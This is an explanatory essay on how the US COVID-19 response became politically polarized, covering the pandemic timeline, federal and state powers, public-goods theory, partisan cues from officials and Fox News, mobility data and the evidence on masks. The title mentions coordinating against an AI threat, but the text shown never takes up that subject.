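# How the COVID-19 response became partisan, and what that suggests about coordinating against an AI threat

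## What happened, and what kinds of cooperation it called for

The COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States in January 2020 and has killed about 1.2 million people there. During 2020 and 2021, wearing a mask, accepting closures, taking a vaccine and trusting the health agencies came to signal which party a person belonged to. Democrats on the whole favoured more precaution and Republicans less. Other countries divided too, to varying degrees. Such a division can do more harm when a task needs nearly everyone's cooperation than when one competent team can do it.

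### From the first case to the end of the emergency

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, reported the first laboratory-confirmed US case on 20 January 2020, in Washington state. On 31 January the secretary of health and human services declared a public health emergency. By the end of February the CDC was reporting cases that probably came from community spread, meaning that patients had caught the virus locally rather than while traveling. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and President Donald Trump, a Republican, declared a national emergency on 13 March. Closures followed within days, at first with support from both parties. New York City closed its public schools, which had 1.1 million pupils, and California ordered residents to stay at home from 19 March. Georgia, Alaska and Oklahoma began to reopen on 24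 April.

Recorded deaths passed 100,000 on 28 May and 200,000 on 22 September. Infections were rising steeply when the Democrat Joe Biden defeated Trump in the presidential election of 3 November, and the country reported 100,000 new cases the next day. During that winter wave, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale, authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December. On 14 December, the day recorded deaths passed 300,000, Sandra Lindsay, a nurse in New York, became the first American to receive a dose outside the trials.

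Vaccine doses were scarce at first. On 11 March 2021 the Biden administration announced that every adult would be eligible by 1 May, and all the states had opened eligibility to adults by 19 April. From then on, whether most adults got vaccinated depended more on willingness than on supply. The Delta variant, first identified in India, became dominant in the early summer and set off a new wave. Omicron, first identified in South Africa, was detected in California on 1 December 2021 and went from 1% to 99% of US infections in six weeks, compared with eighteen weeks for Delta. In early February 2022 more than 2,600 people were dying each day. Hawaii, the last state with a universal indoor mask mandate, ended it that March. The federal emergency expired on 11 May 2023, according to the Department of Health and Human Services page *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*.

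Recorded deaths reached one million in May 2022. CNN (2022) reported that the CDC estimated the true number of deaths between February 2020 and September 2021 to be about 32% higher than the reported number. A later snapshot of CDC's *COVID Data Tracker* lists 1,188,991 deaths, and Reichbind, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Excess death estimates compared with state-reported and observed COVID-19 deaths*, cite an estimate of over 1.2 million. They add that the true burden is unknown because states identify and report these deaths differently. Researchers therefore check the count against excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be expected from earlier years. On any of these figures, roughly three-quarters of the recorded deaths came after Lindsay's injection.

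### Who could decide what

No single office ran the American response. States hold the police power, a general authority to make laws for the health, safety and morals of their inhabitants, while the federal government can use only the powers that the Constitution lists. *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361* (Shen, 2021), a legal analysis for Congress, describes the resulting division of work, in which states and localities issued the stay-at-home orders, limits on gatherings, mask requirements and quarantine rules for travellers, and the federal government supplied guidance, technical help and money. Vice President Mike Pence called the approach "federally supported, state managed, and locally executed". National pandemic plans had long assumed a similar division, as *The Roles of the State and Federal Governments in a Pandemic* (2020) points out.

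The federal government had firmer control at the borders. In January 2020 the CDC ordered a 14-day quarantine for 195 citizens whom the government had flown home from China, and in March it stopped cruise ships from sailing. Federal powers inside the country were narrower and open to dispute. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 allows federal health officials to issue regulations "necessary" to prevent disease from spreading between states or from abroad. Shen explains that a narrow reading of the section covers little beyond enforcing quarantine, while a broad reading might even allow a national mask mandate.

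The CDC tested the limits of its authority in September 2020 by halting evictions of many tenants across the country, reasoning that people who lost their homes would crowd together and spread the virus. The Supreme Court and several lower courts later ruled against the agency's eviction orders, and the National Academies' *Improving the CDC Quarantine Station Network's Response to Emerging Threats* (2022) treats those rulings as a sign that judges read the statute narrowly. In April 2022, a federal judge in Florida struck down the CDC's mask requirement for public transport. Most of the agency's famous pronouncements, including its April 2020 advice to wear masks outside the home, were nonbinding recommendations.

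The FDA could allow the use of a test, drug or vaccine on incomplete evidence through an emergency use authorization, and could later revoke it, as it did in June 2020 for the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. A committee of outside experts advised the CDC on who should be vaccinated first. On 3 December 2020, eight days before the FDA authorized the first vaccine, it recommended starting with health workers and residents of long-term care homes. The states then set their own timetables.

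Governors, mayors and county officials made the decisions that people noticed most, and governors run for office under party labels. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders* (Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues, 2020) reports that between March and May 2020, 42 states and territories ordered at least some of their residents to stay at home, which affected 2,355 of the country's 3,233 counties. Eight issued only advice, and six issued neither orders nor advice. Nobody coordinated these orders nationally, as *Stay-at-home orders associate with subsequent decreases in COVID-19 cases and fatalities* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2021) notes, and that let researchers compare places with different rules. It also meant that the rules could follow party control as well as local conditions.

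### Two meanings of polarization

Political scientists use the word "polarization" for two things. The systematic review *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ipekci, Filsinger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual definitions and measures. Political polarization is the distance between party groups in their opinions and policy preferences. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, and it can be high or low however far apart the groups' opinions are.

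Researchers usually measure political polarization by surveying people about their position on a left–right scale and their views on particular issues, then comparing the parties' average answers. If people rate their support for closing restaurants from 0 to 10, and Democrats average 8 while Republicans average 5, the gap is 3. If the Republican average falls to 3 a year later and the Democratic average stays at 8, the gap grows to 5. A party can average 5 because everyone answers 5 or because half answer 0 and half answer 10, so researchers also look at how widely the answers spread and whether they cluster at the two ends.

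Researchers commonly measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate how warmly they feel towards each party's members, typically up to 100 degrees. The score is the gap between the two ratings, so someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 25 has a score of 55. Her neighbour in the other party may agree with her exactly about restaurants and still have the same score.

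The two measures can also relate differently to health behaviour. Ipekci and colleagues screened 2,021 articles and found only nine that measured either kind of polarization and related it to COVID-19 outcomes. Four linked higher political polarization to lower vaccine uptake or intent. Results for affective polarization and vaccination were mixed, and in one American study from 2020, among people whose governor came from the other party, those with stronger affective polarization reported taking slightly more precautions. All nine studies took their measurements at a single point in time, so they cannot establish whether polarization changed behaviour or disputes over the pandemic increased polarization. The reviewers excluded another 31 papers because they measured party identity instead. Much pandemic research likewise compares Democrats with Republicans, which shows how far they differ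 on masks or vaccines but not how much they dislike each other.

### Why one person's precaution protects another

Preventing one infection can also prevent later ones. If each infected person infects two more, one case leads to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 new cases over the next five rounds, or 62 in all. Someone who avoids that first infection by staying home may spare dozens of other people, although some of them would have caught the virus another way. Moreland and colleagues similarly argue that stay-at-home orders can slow the spread because less movement means fewer close contacts outside the household. Their phone data showed less movement in nearly all counties under mandatory orders, but they did not measure illness or deaths.

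A person who takes a precaution bears all of the burden but receives only part of the benefit. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good, and they call it free riding when someone enjoys it but leaves the effort to others. COVID-19 widened the gap between private and shared benefit because the risk was so uneven. By December 2021, one in 100 Americans aged 65 or over had died of it. A healthy 25-year-old faced much less risk but could still infect a grandparent. People also could not reliably tell when they were a danger to others, because those without symptoms could spread the virus.

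For vaccines, the balance between protecting oneself and protecting others shifted over time. The FDA had authorized them on evidence that they kept people from falling ill, as Shen notes, and data on transmission came later. In March 2021, a CDC study of health workers and other essential workers found that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines cut the risk of infection by 90%, which made vaccination look highly protective of others too. In July, after the Delta variant had arrived, the CDC published data from an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, which suggested that vaccinated people who caught Delta could pass it on. The appeal to protect others became somewhat weaker that summer. The appeal to self-interest held up much better. During the Omicron wave, adults with three doses were 94% less likely than unvaccinated adults to need a ventilator or die.

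### Three kinds of shared task

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives to economists' traditional assumption that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In some cases, the smallest contribution sets the level for the whole community, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. In others, only the largest contribution matters, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success is enough. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, later applied the distinction to global problems, including smallpox eradication, in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

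The rules are easiest to compare with an example in which three communities put in efforts of 2, 5 and 8, and then the least willing one drops to 0.

| Task | What counts | Result with 2, 5 and 8 | Result with 0, 5 and 8 | Pandemic example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-effort | The sum | 15 | 13 | Masks, distancing, getting vaccinated |
| Best-shot | The largest effort | 8 | 8 | Inventing a vaccine |
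| Weakest-link | The smallest effort | 2 | 0 | Keeping a virus out or eliminating it |

A reluctant minority makes a total-effort task less successful, causes a weakest-link task to fail, and has no effect on a best-shot task as long as the strongest contributor keeps going.

The American response began as a weakest-link task, in which a barrier has to hold everywhere. In early February 2020 the government routed flights from China through eleven airports and barred most foreign nationals who had recently been there, but within weeks the virus was spreading locally. New Zealand, a remote island country, did better and in October 2020 lifted its restrictions after containing a cluster of 179 cases in Auckland. Even a fast reaction may come too late. The United States announced limits on travel from southern Africa on 26 November 2021, the day Omicron was named, and found its first case of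 the variant five days later.

Once the virus was circulating, slowing it became a total-effort task, meaning that the result depended on the sum of everyone's contributions. The non-drug measures (masks, distancing, closures and travel limits) all worked by reducing chances for infection, and each person's compliance helped a little. The sum is only an approximation, because an outbreak shrinks only once transmission falls below a threshold. If each case would otherwise lead to two more, cutting transmission by 40% still leaves the outbreak growing (1.2 new cases for each old one), while cutting it by 60% makes it shrink (0.8). Near that threshold, a modest number of people who refuse can determine whether the outbreak grows or shrinks.

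Inventing a vaccine was a best-shot task, which the federal government took on through Operation Warp Speed. It funded six candidates, and the failure of one would have mattered little if another worked. Getting people to take the vaccine was a total-effort task again, and a country that did very well at inventing one could still do badly at this.

Hirshleifer's analysis also predicts when people will free ride. Under the weakest-link rule they have good reason to do their part, because anyone who slackens lowers the result for himself too. The best-shot rule tempts everybody to wait for somebody else, so the shortfall is worse than in the ordinary case. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in the laboratory and reports that the results strongly confirmed them. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link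 incentive also explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, because a community is close to a weakest-link situation when survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

The pandemic fits this account only in part. By the summer of 2020 no single person's lapse could visibly doom a town, so the pressure to cooperate that Hirshleifer saw in disasters was weak. More important, the theory is about people who want the shared result but would like others to do the work. Someone who believes the virus is mild or masks do nothing is not free riding, because he does not accept that there is a task to share. Fines and rewards may move a free rider, but they do much less to change the mind of someone who disputes the danger. In 2020 Americans were increasingly taking their view of the danger from their party.

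## How politicians and news media split the public

Few people can judge a new virus for themselves, so they rely on people they trust, and for many Americans those include their party's leaders. Political scientists use the term elite cue for a signal from a politician or other prominent figure about what supporters should think or do. In the usual account of 2020, party leaders gave conflicting cues about the virus, partisan news media repeated them, and supporters acted on them. Precautions then became partisan markers, or signs of which party someone supported. Researchers have good evidence that cues differed and that television changed behaviour a little, but less evidence about how people interpreted one another's precautions.

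### What officials told the public

In *Elusive consensus* (2020), Green, Edgerton and colleagues studied tweets that members of Congress sent between 17 January and 31 March 2020. Using only a tweet's text and date, a computer program correctly identified the author's party 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Democrats wrote about the crisis more often and stressed the threats to public health and American workers, while Republicans put more emphasis on China and businesses. The difference between the parties' tweets peaked in mid-February, about a month before the national emergency was declared, and continued into March.

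A classifier can tell two authors apart because they write about different subjects. It could easily separate a tweet about sick pay from one about loans to small firms, even if both authors thought the virus was dangerous. The 76% figure therefore measures how distinctive each party's messages were, not how much they contradicted each other.

President Trump's messages about the virus were blunter, and they changed direction twice. The Voter Study Group's *Symptoms Vary* (2020), an analysis of opinion polls on COVID-19, Ebola and Zika, lists his statements by date. In late February he called the situation "very much under control", and on 10 March he said the virus "will go away." Within a week he restricted travel from Europe, declared a national emergency and issued distancing guidelines. At the end of March he warned that the next two weeks would be very bad. Later in the spring he pressed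 for reopening and said that states such as Michigan needed to be "liberated". Democratic leaders warned about the virus more consistently.

Heseltine's *Polarizing Online Elite Rhetoric at the Federal, State, and Local Level* analyzed over four million social media posts by officials from January 2020 to September 2022. Early in the pandemic, officials at every level of government became less divisive. Their messages about COVID-19 later grew more polarizing, especially among Republicans. Federal officials posted about the pandemic less often than state and local officials did, but their posts about it were more divisive.

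The early truce that Heseltine describes can be consistent with the findings of Green and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Green and colleagues looked only at Congress and asked whether the parties' messages were distinguishable, which they can be even when politicians have stopped attacking each other, if the parties talk about different subjects. The difference that Green and colleagues found was already past its peak in March.

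The truce was also hard to sustain online. In *Meaningful messaging*, Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021) scored the tone of 12,031 Facebook posts about COVID-19 by members of Congress from March to October 2020. The parties' average tone was more similar at first than later, when Democrats were consistently more negative or neutral and Republicans more positive. Negative posts from either party drew more reactions and shares, which gave politicians who wanted attention a reason to write them.

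### What television added

Fox News, the leading cable news channel, has a conservative audience. Several of its hosts played down the virus in the first weeks, and on 13 March one told viewers that it was "the safest time to fly". Comparing Fox viewers with everyone else cannot show whether such remarks had an effect, because people who already doubted the danger may have preferred a channel that agreed with them. To measure the effect, researchers needed to find something that led people to watch Fox but was unrelated to their opinions.

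Cable companies place Fox News at different positions in different towns, and a channel near the start of the list attracts more viewers. If the position is unrelated to what residents already believed, differences in behaviour between those towns can reveal the effect of the extra viewing. Simonov, Sacher and colleagues used this method with location data from about 8 million phones. The published version of their study, *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2022), estimates that a 10% increase in Fox viewing lowered compliance with staying at home by 0.76 percentage points, or roughly 760 people in a town of 100,000. The results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, were inconclusive but pointed towards slightly more staying at home.

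Ananyev, Poyker and Tian (2021), in *The safest time to fly*, ran a similar test using data from 15 to 17 million smartphones. They used channel positions from 2005 because Fox later lobbied for better ones. Before the national emergency, people moved around about equally in places with high and low exposure to Fox. Afterwards, travel fell less in the more exposed places. A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) corresponded to a gap of about half a percentage point. The effect remained after controlling for the 2016 Republican vote and lasted at least four weeks, although Fox began putting more emphasis on distancing after 13 March.

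Comparing two Fox hosts avoids the problem of comparing conservatives with liberals. Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson hosted the network's two most-watched programmes, and Carlson treated the virus as a serious danger earlier than Hannity did. Bursztyn and colleagues used transcripts to document this difference and polled more than 1,000 Fox viewers about how they had responded. The Hill's *Coronavirus deaths greater where viewers prefer Hannity over Carlson* reports that they linked greater viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson with more cases and deaths early in the pandemic. Fox accused the researchers of "reckless disregard for the truth".

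The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on movement. Ananyev and colleagues estimate that a typical difference in channel position changed the number of deaths by 2.2% by the end of March. But they found no difference in movement between these places until 13 March, and COVID-19 deaths usually occur weeks after infection. Differences in behaviour over those eighteen days could therefore have caused few of the deaths recorded by 31 March.

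Television's influence continued into the vaccine campaign. *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* estimates that, in May and June 2021, an extra weekly hour of Fox in the average household reduced weekly full vaccinations by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100 people. It found no effect for the other major networks.

### When the public split

Party differences appeared before most Americans had changed their lives. In polls that the Voter Study Group compiled, Democrats were more concerned about the virus than Republicans throughout the outbreak. The share of Republicans who were at least somewhat concerned fell from 68% in mid-February to 52% in the poll of 8–10 March, while cases were rising. In a poll that Fox News reported, taken almost entirely before the national emergency was declared, six in ten Democrats had stopped or planned to stop going to large gatherings, compared with three in ten Republicans.

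KFF, a health-policy research organization, also found a wide gap in precautions that month. ABC7 Chicago's *Democrats more worried than Republicans about virus, but all concerned* reported Gallup figures that showed a wide gap too. Distrust of experts cannot explain these early differences, because the Marist Poll found that at least eight in ten people in each party trusted public-health officials for information about the virus.

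Around 12 March, Ipsos (2020) found the public evenly divided, at 39% each, on whether to cancel all large events. Within about two weeks, most people in both parties accepted far stricter measures. In a Pew Research Center survey of 19–24 March, 94% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans called school closures necessary. The COVID States Project's *COVD-19 National and State Data* found that more than 90% of Americans approved of cancelling major events and of asking people to stay home.

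*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) found clear party differences in a survey of 3,000 adults on 20–23 March 2020. The researchers asked 38 questions about behaviour, worries and policies, and compared Democrats with Republicans of similar age, education, income and other characteristics in the same state and similar kinds of county. Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely to be avoiding contact with others and 9 points more likely to be washing their hands more often. A statistical procedure for choosing the best predictors of each answer selected being a Democrat for 31 of the 38 questions. The next most frequent predictor, having only a high-school education, was selected for 17.

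| Survey in March 2020 | What people reported or believed | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 13–15 March, reported by ABC7 Chicago | Avoiding small gatherings | 32% | 12% | 20 |
| KFF, March | Cancelled plans to attend large gatherings | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Pew Research Center, 19–24 March | School closures were necessary | 94% | 85% | 9 |
| Gadarian and colleagues, 20–23 March | Avoiding gatherings | – | – | 12, after adjustment |

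The findings of agreement and of division are compatible. Large majorities in both parties can approve of a measure even if one majority is larger. People can also approve of closing schools and still see their friends, so agreement on policy need not produce equal caution. Gadarian and colleagues measured policy opinions on a five-point scale, which separates strong supporters from lukewarm ones, unlike a count of everyone in favour. They found Democrats much more supportive of cancelling public events at a time when most Republicans supported it too.

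However, one late-March poll, Navigator Research's *A Brewing Crisis of Confidence*, found Democrats and Republicans distancing in comparable numbers. State orders were spreading that week and constrained everyone, which may have narrowed the difference. Self-reports are also imperfect evidence, since Democrats may overstate their precautions to fit their party's image and Republicans may understate theirs. Gadarian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that studies of actual movement also found party differences.

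Researchers at UCLA (2020), who ran the Nationscape survey used by the Voter Study Group, reported little partisan division over precautions in their data up to 29 April. That was a fair description of opinion on closures, although the survey already showed a slip in Republican support for some restrictions in late April. By late June, Republican support had dropped from 87% to 63% for limiting gatherings to fewer than ten people, and from 81% to 52% for restricting non-essential travel. Democratic support fell less. A party gap in concern and precautions existed by early March, but broad agreement on closures lasted roughly six weeks from mid-March.

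### Whether supporters followed their leaders

Republican concern moved with Trump's statements. It fell in late February and early March while he was playing down the virus, and rose after he changed his tone. It peaked in early April, just after his gravest warnings, then fell to 68% by late May as he called for reopening. HuffPost reported that Republican support for cancelling large events rose from 55% to 70% during the week in March when Trump announced he was cancelling his rallies.

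On their own, the increases in Republicans' concern are weak evidence of Trump's influence, because that month's alarming news could have worried them regardless of what he said. Concern also rose among Democrats, and Pew Research Center (2020) found increases both in states with many cases and in states with few. The earlier fall in Republicans' concern is harder to explain by the news, because it happened as the outbreak grew.

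More evidence comes from people who follow politics closely, who are more likely to hear what their leaders say. Nationscape, which interviewed about 6,300 people each week, tested political knowledge by asking for the length of a senator's term and the name of the chief justice. Among Republicans who got both questions right, support for limits on gatherings fell by 28 percentage points during the spring, compared with 18 points among those who got both wrong. Support among well-informed Democrats hardly fell. Fatigue with restrictions doesn't obviously explain why support fell fastest among the best-informed Republicans. However, these Republicans may have been more conservative to begin with. Politicians also follow their voters, so some of Trump's statements may have reflected a change already under way.

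Partisan cues had less effect on people who are easily disgusted. The Voter Study Group measured sensitivity to disgust by asking, for example, whether respondents would avoid a favourite restaurant if the cook had a cold. Party differences in concern about the virus and in support for travel restrictions nearly disappeared among the most squeamish respondents.

Party supporters could also divide without partisan television. Gadarian and colleagues found that the party gap remained after accounting for right-wing news consumption, and that it was not generally wider among people who consumed such news. This is consistent with the channel-number studies, which found that extra viewing had a real but small effect. People could also hear the same cues directly from Trump, from local politicians or from friends.

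### How a precaution becomes a marker

Even a modest difference between parties in a visible behaviour can help people guess a stranger's party. Suppose a town has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and 80 of the Democrats wear masks but only 50 of the Republicans do. Someone who guesses that a mask-wearer is a Democrat will be right 62% of the time (80 out of 130), and guessing that a person without a mask is a Republican will be right 71% of the time (50 out of 70). Neighbours can therefore take a mask as a sign of party, even though the wearer may only want to avoid infection. Someone who dislikes the other party then has a new reason to wear a mask or go without one, which is to avoid looking like one of its members.

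Beramendi and Rodden cautiously conclude in *Polarization and Accountability in Covid Times* that some Americans came to view masks, distancing and eventually vaccination as "ideological statements". They infer this from differences in behaviour between Republican and Democratic areas. Testing it directly would require finding out what people conclude about a stranger who wears a mask, and whether expecting that judgement affects whether they wear one themselves.

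### Other explanations for the split

Local danger was probably not the main reason Democrats were more cautious than Republicans. The virus did strike large, heavily Democratic cities first, and Beramendi and Rodden found about 5 more deaths per 100,000 people in the first wave for every 10 additional points of Democratic vote in a county. But Gadarian and colleagues found the same party differences after accounting for cases and deaths in each county. The gap in concern also doubled within large central cities between March and June, from 6 points to 12, and grew in smaller cities and rural areas. From September 2020, Republican counties had the higher death rates. If local danger had been the main cause, the party gap should then have closed or reversed, but *A tale of two pandemics* reports that gaps in precautions and beliefs persisted.

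Geography probably mattered more for politicians than for individual voters. Beramendi and Rodden argue that Republican officials had little reason to accept costly measures that seemed to help mainly the other party's supporters. Heseltine found that officials wrote more about COVID-19 and used less polarizing language when local case counts were high, which fits this argument.

Another explanation is that the parties view government differently. Closures and large relief programmes meant more regulation and spending, which Democrats generally find easier to accept, so a Republican leader who endorsed them risked seeming to move left. This helps explain why Republican opposition to closures won support, but it does not fit much of the early evidence. In March, 86% of Republicans supported closing businesses. Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to support some very intrusive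 measures. For example, 48% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted to stop even US citizens from entering the country until the outbreak ended. The parties also differed on handwashing, which involves no government intrusion. Beramendi and Rodden themselves can imagine the reverse outcome, with the right demanding strict enforcement and the left defending civil liberties.

Earlier outbreaks are also evidence against a fixed difference between the parties. In 2014, when the Democrat Barack Obama was president, Republicans were more concerned about Ebola than Democrats were. Obama was still president during the Zika outbreak of 2016, but the party gaps in concern were small and inconsistent, so people don't simply worry more when the other party is in charge. Republican leaders had talked a lot about Ebola. Zika received much less coverage, and the fight in Congress was largely over attempts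 to use the funding bill to defund Planned Parenthood, a provider of reproductive health care. The comparison suggests that people's concern depends on cues from politicians and the media, although it covers only two outbreaks.

Beramendi and Rodden's main explanation concerns accountability, and they express it as a simple formula. A voter's rating of a leader equals the leader's perceived competence minus a penalty for disagreement, which grows with the square of the distance between their positions:

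rating = competence − a × (distance)²

Here *a* is the weight that the voter gives to ideology. Suppose *a* is 1 and a voter agrees completely with her own party's leader. If the other party's leader is 2 steps away on the political scale, he must seem more competent by over 4 points to win her vote. If she sees him as 4 steps away, he needs a lead of over 16 points. Leaders whose supporters fear the other side can therefore fail badly and still keep their votes, so they have less reason to take unpopular measures that would save lives.

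Opinions of Trump's performance followed party from the start. In a poll of 11–12 March, reported in Good Morning America's *Two-thirds of Americans concerned about contracting coronavirus* (2020), 86% of Republicans approved of his handling of the crisis and 86% of Democrats disapproved, although 73% of Americans had not yet cancelled or postponed anything. In November, his vote share rose by an average of four points over 2016 in the 100 counties with the highest death rates, but many of those counties were rural and already Republican. Beramendi and Rodden regard the effect of deaths on his vote as unsettled. They cite an analysis by Baccini and colleagues that accounts for other differences between counties and finds that deaths reduced Trump's vote.

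Even if the theory is right, it explains why leaders could play down the virus without much political risk, but not why their supporters believed them. It therefore complements the evidence on cues more than it competes with it. It also suggests why the dispute spread beyond closures. Beramendi and Rodden argue that once scepticism about closures had proved popular with Republican voters, it made strategic sense for politicians to extend it to masks and vaccines.

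## Masks, distancing and closures

Phone location data, which the studies of Fox News also used, let researchers check what people told pollsters about their precautions. Data companies pool the locations that apps record, so researchers could count how often people in each county left home or visited a shop and compare the totals with the county's 2016 vote. But the data can show only that a phone's owner went to a restaurant, not whether they sat outdoors, and the county totals include Democrats even in places that voted heavily for Trump.

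### What the phones recorded

Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues used data from about 15 million phones a day between March and May 2020 to measure how far people cut their general movement and their visits to non-essential businesses (*Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*). They found 14% less distancing in counties that had voted for Trump than in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. A county's vote was more strongly associated with distancing than its case count, population density, income, or racial and age make-up. The gap grew over time, which the researchers had not expected, and it persisted under stay-at-home orders. Infections and deaths later grew faster in the Trump counties. The researchers caution that these correlations do not prove that party caused the difference (*People in the pro-Trump parts of the U.S. stayed at home less*,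 2020).

Trump counties were also more rural, and the virus and the closures generally reached them later. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) tried to account for such differences in *Polarization and public health*. They used data from about 45 million devices to count visits to shops, restaurants, hospitals and other places, and compared counties in the same state and week after adjusting for density, income, occupations, weather, cases and deaths. In the week of 6 April, when Americans were going out least, a county that gave Trump about 81% of its vote had 11.5% more visits than one that gave him about 41%. The gap peaked at 15.2% in the week of 11 May. Using the same method, they found no similar gap in 2019.

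These percentages can make the difference look larger than it was, because people in both places had given up a large share of their outings. Visits had fallen by 64% since January. If the less Republican county went from 100 visits to 36, the more Republican one went from 100 to about 40. By mid-May the figures would have been about 50 and 57.

Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 adults in early April, which let them compare individuals. Strong Democrats reported cutting their contact with others by 72% and strong Republicans by 68%. The two groups disagreed more about the danger. Strong Democrats put the chance of catching the virus within a month without distancing at 60.5%, and strong Republicans put it at 49.6%. Strong Democrats also predicted about 231,000 new US cases in April, compared with about 174,000 among strong Republicans.

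To test whether people were only giving the answer that suited their party, the researchers told a random half of the sample that accurate predictions could win up to $100. The money narrowed the party gap on an openly political question but not on the number of cases, so respondents probably believed their case predictions. Respondents from both parties predicted far too few cases. The country confirmed more than 800,000 new ones that month.

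People may also have been reacting to who gave the advice. Grossman, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors’ recommendations for COVID-19 prevention*, read the tweets of all 50 governors to find the date each first urged residents to stay at home. They compared movement before and after that date in 3,100 counties. The advice added 10.4 minutes a day to the time the median phone spent at home, about as much as the legal orders that followed. By 21 March, 16 Democratic governors but only 4 Republicans had given this advice.

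Republican-leaning counties responded to Democratic governors about as strongly as Democratic-leaning counties did. The gap arose under Republican governors, whose advice had more effect in Democratic-leaning counties. This is evidence against the idea that Republicans were defying the other party, which should have made the gap widest under Democratic governors. Grossman and colleagues suggest that a Republican governor who urged caution in March 2020 was more credible to Democrats because he was departing from his party's line. His own voters were also hearing from Trump, which may be why they responded less.

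### How masks became a partisan marker

Masks were not clearly partisan at first. On 29 February 2020 the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans to stop buying them. He said masks did not protect the general public and that health workers needed the supply, two claims that many people found hard to reconcile. The CDC changed its advice on 3 April, citing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Trump announced the new recommendation, stressed that it was voluntary and said he did not think he would follow it. Morning Consult's *In April, Half of the Public Had Worn a Face Mask* describes a poll taken the next week, in which half of adults were wearing masks at least sometimes and 26% always did so in public.

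Trump rarely wore a mask that spring. BloombergQuint's *Why Americans Say They Are, or Aren’t, Wearing Face Masks* reports that when asked about requiring them, he said Americans should "do what makes you feel good". Adams, who by then supported masks, argued that wearing them would give people more freedom to go out. In early June, 76% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said they usually wore masks in shops.

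The gap then narrowed. Pew Research Center's *More Americans say they are regularly wearing masks in stores* (2020) puts mask use in August at 92% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans. In the Mountain states it rose from 52% to 85% of adults in two months. Cases had climbed steeply across the South and Southwest, more Republican leaders had required masks, and in July Trump had worn one in public and urged others to do the same. These changes came too close together to tell which mattered most. TechNewsLit (2020) reported that 87% of adults were wearing masks in shops by November. By their own account, then, most Republicans were wearing masks during the worst months before the vaccines.

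The fiercest disputes were over mandates. In July 2020 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, required masks in most counties, though he had earlier stopped local governments from fining people who went without them. The same month, Georgia's Republican governor, Brian Kemp, sued Atlanta's Democratic mayor over her city's mask mandate. In May 2021 the CDC told vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks in most indoor places, and in July, as Delta spread, it asked many of them to start again. Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in frequent mask wearing among Republicans since February* (2021) reports that far fewer Republicans were wearing masks frequently by September. Florida and Texas tried to stop schools from requiring masks. YouGov found that 84% of Democrats but only 27% of Republicans supported school mask requirements.

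That 57-point gap is more than three times the 16-point gap in mask use in August 2020. The two polls measured different things, but the comparison suggests that people who disagreed deeply about mandates could still behave fairly similarly. Opinions in both parties also stopped reflecting local danger. Morning Consult's *With States Lifting Mask Mandates* (2022) found that in February 2022 half of Democrats wanted people to wear masks indoors for as long as the pandemic lasted, even where there were few new cases. About the same share of Republicans wanted no more mandates at all. CNN (2022) reported that two months later Democrats were still 55 points more likely than Republicans to say that people should keep wearing masks in some public places. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on COVID-19 risk and the country’s response to health emergencies* notes that mask-wearing in shops later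 became rare in both parties.

### Whether masks worked

All of these figures concern compliance, which doesn't show whether a measure worked. Most mask trials test the effect of a campaign to promote masks rather than the mask itself. Such a campaign may achieve little because many people ignore it or catch the virus at home, even if a mask filters the virus well when worn properly.

The largest mask trial took place in Bangladesh between November 2020 and April 2021. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, who reported it in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (2022), randomly assigned 600 villages, with about 342,000 adults, to either a mask campaign or a comparison group. In the campaign villages, staff gave out free masks and reminded people to wear them, and local leaders set an example. Mask use rose to 42% there, compared with 13% in the comparison villages. The share of adults who had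 symptoms and a blood test confirming infection was 0.68% in the campaign villages and 0.76% in the comparison villages, a reduction of roughly 9% after adjustment. The reduction was larger with surgical masks, at 11% overall and 35% among people over 60. The result for cloth masks was inconclusive.

Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022) reanalyzed the data and were less convinced. Staff knew which villages had masks and had enrolled noticeably more people there, and the two groups' raw counts of confirmed cases differed by only 20. Even if the original analysis is right, the trial compared villages where 42% of people wore masks with villages where 13% did, so it cannot show what would happen if nearly everyone wore a mask.

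Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, updated its review of masks and other physical measures in January 2023. The reviewers concluded that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference to how many people got a flu-like or COVID-like illness. Their best estimate was a 5% reduction, with an uncertainty range from a 16% reduction to a 9% increase. Only two of the community mask trials, in Bangladesh and Denmark, took place during the pandemic, and in many of the trials few people wore the masks consistently.

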